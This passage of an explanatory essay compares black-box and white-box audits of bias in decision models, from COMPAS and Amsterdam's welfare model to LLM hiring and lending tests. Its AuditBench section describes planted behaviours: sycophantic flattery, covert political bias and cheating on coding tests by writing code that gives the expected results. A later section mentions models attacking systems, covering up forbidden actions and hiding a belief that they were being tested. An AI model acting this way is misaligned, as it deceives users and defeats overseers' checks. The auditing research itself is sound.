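| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use, but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

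The city found the bias by counting errors rather than by reading the curves. To do this, it needed the investigators' conclusions and each applicant's sex and nationality, which the model never received. A curve could show that having more addresses raises the score, but not whether women or migrants have more addresses, or whether the model would wrongly flag them more often. The journalists also had the model score an invented applicant, which they could have done with a black box.

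This is consistent with Rudin's claim that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. But it shows that a readable model without protected attributes can still treat groups unequally, and that its developers may not find out until they test it on real cases. The cause also remains uncertain, even though the model was readable. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population. A low threshold explains less easily why the bias changed direction, though chance may have played some part because there were so few applications.

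After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

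## The case for testing behaviour without explaining it

Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by counting wrongly flagged applicants, without examining why the model flagged them. Some researchers would look for all bias this way. They consider bias a fact about decisions, so they think an auditor should measure decisions and need not explain them.

### Decisions as evidence

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that investigators don't need to read an algorithm's code to show that it discriminates. Reading the code can't in general reveal what a program will do, so they have to run it anyway. Human decision-makers are harder to investigate, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. Anyone with access to a classifier can submit the same application twice with one feature changed, such as the applicant's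 sex, but nobody can make a recruiter repeat an assessment that way.

They don't think a gap between groups proves discrimination, however. The gap could come from the decision rule, the outcome that developers chose to predict, the inputs they supplied, or real differences between the groups. To tell these apart, they want the law to make developers keep their training data and a record of their choices, which goes considerably beyond black-box access.

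Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a bank treats two groups alike, and needs strong enough evidence to reject it. The law can set this presumption, and with it the burden of proof. An auditor can repeat the test unchanged when the bank switches to another model. Cen and Alur concede that such a test can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give an injured person enough to seek a remedy.

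Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that black-box interaction is both. *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widespread belief that there is an important black-box problem.

An auditor can test for bias in two main ways. They can compare the decisions that different groups receive, or run a paired test, which changes one attribute of an application to see whether the decision changes. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that audits in the social sciences are by definition experiments, as paired tests are, whereas audits of algorithms often only observe outcomes.

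### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The best-known group comparison is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The journalists matched COMPAS scores from Broward County with later criminal records and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. They counted a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest as reoffending.

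| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who got a higher score. For black defendants, this was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who got a low score. Both rates disadvantaged black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. ProPublica didn't need the full formula to make this comparison, and the developer, Northpointe, had given it only the basics.

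Northpointe replied that the right comparison was the one in the last row, positive predictive value, which is the share of people with higher scores who went on to reoffend. It was similar for both groups. Equal positive predictive value is a reasonable standard for a judge, who sees a defendant's score but doesn't know what the defendant will do. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS roughly satisfied it. COMPAS was also approximately calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

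*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset raised the measured two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova shows that the two standards conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Call a group's reoffending rate, or base rate, p. The false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV) always satisfy

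FPR = [ p / (1 − p) ] · [ (1 − PPV) / PPV ] · (1 − FNR)

The score correctly identifies a share 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend, and each correct warning comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. A group with a higher base rate gets more correct warnings and therefore more false ones, and the false ones are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

In the Broward data, the recidivism rate p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rates would still be about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. If instead both groups had the false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37% that ProPublica found for all defendants together, about 67% of black defendants given a higher score would reoffend, compared with only 56% of white defendants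 given one. Northpointe could then have argued that the score was unfair to white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people in either group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
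- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions require something close to one of these exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. For the same reason, a more readable model or a better explanation wouldn't remove the conflict.

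Group comparison can measure how far a classifier departs from each standard of fairness, but it can't determine which standard matters. For pretrial detention, there is a strong case for caring about false positives, because people who would not have reoffended might stay in jail. But false positive rates also depend on arrest records, which are not a neutral measure of reoffending.

Calibration alone is weak evidence of fairness, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates with a lending example. Suppose black and white applicants in the same postcode default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. A lender could ignore income and score everyone by postcode. The scores would be calibrated by race, yet the lender would refuse many reliable black borrowers because their neighbours had defaulted.

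### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired-input test of the loan classifier needs neither repayment records nor real applicants. The auditor submits each of the four combinations of income and debt twice, once outside district A and once inside, and compares the decisions. In the two pairs with a steady income, moving inside the district turns a refusal into an approval. In the other two, the bank refuses both versions. So district affects decisions only for people with a steady income, and always in the same direction.

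Comparing approval rates could not show by itself that the bank uses district, because the rates can differ even if the bank lends on income alone. The paired test does not detect unequal approval rates, so such a bank would pass it however large the difference was. Unlike someone looking for a counterfactual explanation, the auditor chooses the change in advance and tries it on many applications.

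Labour economists developed this kind of test to study employers by sending out identical résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names got more replies than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the design to language models, using four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two candidates in each of the 24,024 pairs have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name.

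Paired tests of language models have given inconsistent results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one audit in which models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and another in which models' hiring recommendations favoured white female names. It also describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, with the analysis fixed in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking applicants affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. A result from one prompt and answer format may therefore not hold for another.

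### Letting a language model choose what to vary

Most paired tests cover only attributes that the researchers chose beforehand, usually race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate this choice. They look for attributes that affect a language model's decisions but that it doesn't cite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Their procedure needs only black-box access:

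1. **Propose concepts.** The procedure sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts and suggests concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.

2. **Write the pairs.** Another language model rewrites each application in two versions, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or reverses it. A third model judges up to 100 pairs per concept and discards the concept if more than a quarter of the pairs change too much else.

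3. **Remove concepts that the model discusses openly.** If the tested model already cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, the procedure drops it.

4. **Compare the decisions.** McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decision flips. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, 60 applicants get a loan only in the minority-religion version and 20 only in the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, the 80 flips should divide about evenly. The test statistic is (60 − 20)²/(60 + 20) = 20, and chance would produce a value this large less than once in 100,000 tries. The effect size is (60 − 20)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

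5. **Correct for the number of tests.** With 100 concepts and the usual 5% significance level, about five would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of concepts, so each of the 100 would need a p-value below 0.0005.

6. **Stop early where possible.** The test begins with about 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities, so the O'Brien–Fleming rule demands much stronger evidence early on. With 100 concepts, the p-value would have to be below about 0.000001 to stop halfway. The procedure also abandons a concept that has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance.

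7. **Check the stated reasons.** Another language model reads the reasoning in the pairs that flipped. If more than 30% of it cites the concept as a reason, the procedure drops the concept, because a person who read the reasoning could have noticed the influence.

Interpreting the flips in the loan example took no statistics, because that classifier always gives the same output for the same application. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so some decisions flip by chance, and a tester has to check whether they flip more often in one direction.

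Early stopping saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost $5,043, or about $97 for each bias it reported.

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases to check whether the procedure could find them. They instructed one model to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, all in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the language model that checked the reasoning wrongly concluded that the tested model had cited the concept. This is good evidence that the method can detect an influence somebody has already proposed, but not that it can generate the right proposals.

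### What seven models favoured

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview candidates for a software job (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications). The table gives the number of models, out of seven, that favoured each attribute without citing it:

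| Favoured attribute | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 | – |
| Good English | – | 3 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 | – |
| Spanish skills | 1 | – | – |

The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0, with most between 3 and 5. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group.

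A dash can mean that an attribute influenced the decisions but the model's answers mentioned it too often for the procedure to count it. Good English raised the chance of an interview by 21.5 points in one follow-up test, but the procedure excluded it because 79% of the model's answers mentioned it. Grok had no reported biases in admissions largely because its answers mentioned demographic factors so often. The table therefore shows which influences a reader of the reasoning would miss, and can't be used to rank the models by fairness.

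Claude Sonnet 4 judged pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable when it rejected one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other. Neither answer mentioned religion. Across all the pairs where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the answers cited religion.

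Ethnicity had the largest effect on Claude's loan decisions, at 6 points. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude called the figure suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud when he described himself as Caucasian, but called it a strong income and approved the loan when he described himself as African American. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity mattered.

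The sizes of the biases are less certain than their directions. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline effects, but keeping only significant results tends to exaggerate the effects that remain. The 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 reported biases include zero, perhaps partly because the method used to calculate them ignores the pairing. The 52 biases also overlap. In hiring, for instance, the researchers tested gender in six ways, including different names, different pronouns and the word "male" before a job title. When they repeated the loan test on one model with five random seeds, however, they found a gender effect every time and never found opposite biases in different runs.

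The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not the shift is unfair. An employer might reasonably value Spanish even if the job description doesn't mention it. A lender's preference based on religion is much harder to defend, but the statistical test treats both the same way, so someone has to decide which results are discrimination.

### What paired tests miss

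Some attributes are hard to change without changing others. When the language model rewrote résumés to make candidates seem older, it also gave them longer careers, and when it made résumés longer, it added accomplishments. The quality check rejected both concepts, along with 233 others out of 556. This prevented false conclusions, but it meant that this version of the age test never took place, although age is an obvious thing to check in hiring. The pairs that passed were not always natural. One application gave Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, a combination few real applicants would have.

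Auditors can also fail to think of the attribute that matters. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites Amazon's internal recruiting tool, which learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A test that changed only the candidates' names could have missed this. Asking a language model to suggest attributes widens the search, but the model misses some too.

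Proxies cause a related problem. An auditor who changed only the applicant's ethnicity would find no effect on the loan classifier, and would have to know to vary district instead. Proxies are harder to find when a classifier uses many weak ones. With the sample sizes and corrections typical of their study, Arcuschin and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 percentage points or more. Ten features that each shifted decisions by half a point could all escape detection and still disadvantage the same group. Comparing approval rates might reveal the total effect, but wouldn't separate it from real differences between applicants.

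Even a convincing result doesn't show a developer how to repair the model. The bank can delete the term that combines income and district, but a language model has no such term. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against women and minorities, which would explain the direction of their results. They have no direct evidence for this, and say a clean test could compare a model before and after that training. A developer who sees only the flipped decisions can retrain the model and test it again, but has to guess what to change. Removing the bias through the model's internals requires white-box access.

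## The case for looking inside the model

The bank can explain its own loan classifier without queries, by reading the formula and tracing how each feature changes the score. When a model has no readable formula, developers and auditors with white-box access can still calculate some explanations exactly, check whether the model encodes information about a protected attribute, and sometimes remove that information. These methods are model-specific, so a bank that replaced its decision trees with a neural network would need different ones.

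### Exact attributions for decision trees

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, where KernelSHAP usually has to estimate them from a sample of coalitions. A tree gives each case the value of the leaf it reaches, and only the features on the path to a leaf determine whether a case reaches it. At a split on a feature that the coalition hides, TreeSHAP sends the case down both branches and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. It keeps a running count of the coalitions of each size, so it never lists them all. The number of steps grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, but doesn't double with every extra feature. A model with 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and six levels, needs on the order of 100 × 64 × 6², or about 230,000, steps per decision.

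The bank's yes-or-no decisions fit a tree that splits on income and then on district, with one leaf that approves. If each split divides the training cases evenly, a quarter of them reach that leaf. Fixing the refused applicant's steady income raises the share to a half, and fixing the address outside district A lowers it to zero. Income adds 0.25 if fixed before district and nothing if fixed after, an average of +0.125. District subtracts 0.25 if fixed first and 0.5 if fixed second, an average of −0.375. The tree doesn't use debt, so debt gets zero. These values match the earlier ones and are computed without querying the model, but they still depend on the choice of background cases.

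### Gradients and integrated gradients

One forward pass and one backward pass through a neural network give all its gradients, which show how the score responds to a slight change in each input. If the loan formula's inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, its gradients would be 0.3 + 0.2·x3 for income, 0.1 for low debt and 0.2·x1 for district. For the refused applicant, these are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Someone who can only query the model would need at least one extra query per input to estimate the same numbers, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. But gradients only describe small changes. The bank's yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero at a score of 0.60, because raising the score to 0.61 doesn't change the decision.

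Integrated gradients cover larger changes. They follow a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and average the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradients at many points on the line. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, f(x) − f(x′), but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with no steady income and high debt who lives outside district A, the refused applicant's attributions are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0 for district. If the baseline applicant lives inside the district instead, the attributions are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1. Both sets add up to 0.4 because both baselines score 0.2.

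### Reading internal activity

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of these numbers. They usually find a direction by averaging the activations for inputs with the concept and subtracting the average for inputs without it. A related tool, the probe, is a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the concept is present.

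A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once without being told what to look for. It approximates a list of activations h as

h ≈ b + Σ aₖ·dₖ

where b is a constant, the dₖ are directions it has learned, and aₖ is the strength of direction k on this input. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the use of many directions, so most of the aₖ are zero. A person or a language model then labels each direction by reading the texts on which it is strong.

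*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together without labels. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and could reveal, for example, a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it.

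All these readings show what information a network has at some stage of its calculation, but they don't by themselves show that the network uses it in its decision.

### Why an auditor might need more than queries

A query can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can prove that a model has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a language model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for signs of pandering in conversations. An auditor with access to the activations could also train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the probe failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of conversations without signs of pandering. An auditor could test a hiring model for information about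 ethnicity in the same way. But a probe may fail because it is too simple, and even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access makes failures easier to find. Gradients show which small change to an input would push the output furthest in the wrong direction, whereas an auditor without internal access has to search by trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed language models as white-box attacks on open ones, then tried them on the closed models. Auditors with internal access can also alter the activations directly, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with ordinary inputs.

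Queries also test a whole system at once. If a moderation service combined a classifier with a list of banned words, an outsider couldn't study the two separately. And a developer who knows the auditor's tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Retraining a model on the cases it got wrong may not remove the cause either, but locating the fault inside the model allows a more precise repair.

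Casper and colleagues also ask for information from outside the model, such as records of how a developer collected the data. Those records might show that an unrepresentative group of people labelled the data. An auditor would then know which biases to test for first.

### Secrecy, cost and skill

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They agree that leaks are a real risk and that someone could harm the public by misusing a stolen model, but they think developers can reduce the risk to about the level they already accept from their own employees.

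One of their proposals is an interface that runs an auditor's white-box tests on the developer's servers without letting the auditor copy the weights. Another gives the auditor a mock model and mock data for designing tests, which the developer then runs on the real model and data. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and laws against conflicts of interest already bind financial auditors, who see equally sensitive information.

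Nobody has fully worked out the interface, however. Sharing a small part of the weights is probably harmless, but some intermediate results could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

The case for internal access is weaker on cost and skill. On-site inspections are expensive, and the tools for reading activations are still imperfect and need specialists. Internal access also helps little with some questions. For example, Goyal and colleagues found extra queries more useful for measuring the gap between two groups' average predictions. An official who only wants approval rates has little reason to pay for specialists. The expense is easier to justify if internal access allows a repair that developers can't make from outside.

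### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

The best evidence of such a repair comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models screen real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and tried four instructions not to discriminate. These instructions worked in a simple version of the task, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups when the prompt also gave a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One open model, Mistral Small 24B, went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates.

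The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, but their size was hard to predict. When the prompt included a description of Meta and asked for only a yes or no, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, and returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

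Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They found one direction for race and one for gender by comparing average activations for the two groups, using short artificial scenarios. For each direction u, they calculated the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along it. During screening, they moved every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − Σ ( ⟨v, u⟩ − b )·u

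Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and the sum covers the two directions. If the average position along the race direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, activations at 2.8 and 1.3 both move to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes between candidates. The edit applies in every layer and at every word or word fragment.

Afterwards, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. In the simple task, where the models had little bias to remove, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit also had a cost, which Karvonen and Marks measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

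| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero, damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

The edit also worked when a college served as a proxy for race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this preference, which removing names can't prevent. Race is the most likely explanation for the preference, because the race direction came from separate data that had nothing to do with these colleges, although a college also signals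 prestige and location.

This is strong evidence that internal access can help correct a classifier, but the researchers knew which attributes to remove. They covered only Black and white candidates who were men or women, and their prompts typically had no detailed job descriptions. They couldn't edit the commercial models because they had no access to the activations. They still needed paired-input tests to find out whether the edit worked.

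### Finding the features behind a decision

If an auditor doesn't know which attribute matters, they would have to find it in the model's internals. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible on 720 versions of a small language model with 2 billion parameters. Each version used ten named features to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The researchers had trained each one to follow a random decision tree that used one to four of the features, so they knew which features mattered.

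A stronger language model saw ten random inputs with the resulting decisions, plus the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. A third of the 720 models gave true explanations of their decisions when prompted, a third gave false ones that named the wrong features, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. The table shows the percentage of new decisions predicted correctly:

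| Added to the ten decisions | Untrained explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching refines the gradient method, and circuit tracing follows how internal features influence one another. Gradients and relevance patching added about 3 to 5 points when the model's own explanation was missing or false. The other internal tools added almost nothing. True explanations scored highest, although their margin of error (about 2 points either way) overlaps with that of relevance patching.

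Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the tools failed. For the car decisions, they compared the score each tool gave a feature with whether that feature was in the rule. Being in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the tools that didn't use gradients. Those tools' scores depended mostly on which feature was being scored. They might show clearly that the model had registered a car's colour, even though colour played no part in the decision.

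Gradients were more useful for finding the right features than for predicting decisions. On a combined measure of how many relevant features the written rule included and how many irrelevant ones it left out, relevance patching scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. But predicting decisions also required the right cut-off values, and knowing that price matters doesn't reveal the price at which the answer changes. With the most complicated trees, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of the decisions correctly.

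The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the tools. After 78 experiments, it had gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

The comparison is a little unfair to black-box access because the ten inputs were random, and an auditor who could choose them might change one feature at a time. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions also got 76% to 79% right, close to the gradient methods, without internal access. But it relied on the rule being a tree, which an auditor usually wouldn't know. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a small model with ten labelled features may not represent real systems, but argue that tools that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

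### Finding an unknown behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can identify a model's planted behaviour without a list of features to choose from. Each of its 56 language models has one of 14 such behaviours, which it rarely discloses when asked. For example, one model always flatters users, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. An AI agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. These models aren't classifiers, but the benchmark directly measures what access to a model's internals adds to an audit.

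With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. It used another language model to write the openings of many different texts, then recorded how the audited model continued them. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used another model to generate many varied prompts. Without these generated prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

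Internal tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On some of the harder ones, they did worse than ordinary chat. The worst tool altered the activations to make a model more honest, and success fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

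Useful information from inside a model didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found internal features related to the problems' input and output formats, but the agent just asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. On another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but the agent succeeded in 15 with the best black-box tool.

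These results depend on how the researchers set up the tools. The sparse autoencoder worked from 50 general prompts, while the best black-box tools generated new prompts and could use hints from the agent. These black-box tools also need control over the exact text a model receives, which a public chat service may not allow. The main results come from one base model and one fairly small investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

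### Predicting the effect of a change

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviours that nobody had planted. It introduces CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent searches a model's answers for odd behaviour and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), and it got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The misleading input names had caused the error, since the model made it in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed the inputs a and b.

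The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Another language model received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could query one of the tools up to five times first. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15.

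None of the tools improved the predictions on either model tested. Changing the predicting model didn't help, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly identified a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

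This contrasts with the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In their tests, agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed others at investigating a model researchers deliberately made to misbehave. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, auditors also used the tool to find cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Three of the researchers worked on both papers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to detect because they leave traces in the activations that nothing in the prompt explains. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of a function, so it doesn't stand out. In four published cases where the tool had suggested a cause, they also found that a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

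CHIVE's test excludes tools that change the activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment that the tool is supposed to predict. Its results therefore don't apply to repairs like the one to the hiring models. The test also left out gradients, which did best in Pando. Anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need a prediction, so the test matters mainly as a stand-in for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour.

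The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same records did just as well, so an ordinary model may have no special insight into its own decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about the true explanations in Pando, which came from training on the correct rules.

### Why laboratories still invest in internal tools

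Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, which meant breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

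Lindsey argues for internal tools mainly because outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team often needs to know what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act, and its written output may not show this.

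This is a good reason to develop better internal tools, but it doesn't make the current ones more reliable. The need is also less urgent for many classifiers. A loan model that returns only a score has never produced written reasoning, and a paired-input test of a hiring model works whether or not the model outputs an explanation.

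## Whether outside explanations are true to the model

In the Pando experiments, researchers knew every model's rule, so they could check each tool's answer against it. A bank's neural network has no known rule to check against, so it is hard to tell whether an outside explanation matches what the network does. Correlated features make this harder, because two models can agree on every real applicant and still work differently.

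### Two scores that agree on every real applicant

Suppose that in the bank's data, everyone with a steady income lives in district A and everyone else lives outside it. The bank's score, 0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.2·x1·x3, then gives every real applicant the same result as a simpler score that doesn't include district:

0.2 + 0.5·x1 + 0.1·x2

The simpler score and the bank's score differ only for people who don't appear in the data. For example, a steady earner with low debt who lives outside the district would get the loan under the simpler score but not under the bank's.

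An applicant with all three features at 1 gets 0.8 from both. This person's Shapley values depend on how the method fills in the features it hides:

| Hidden features take values from | Bank's score: income | Bank's score: district | Simpler score: income | Simpler score: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An all-zero baseline | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Any applicants | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
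| Applicants who match on the known features | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last two rows assume that half the applicants have both a steady income and an address in the district, whatever their debt.

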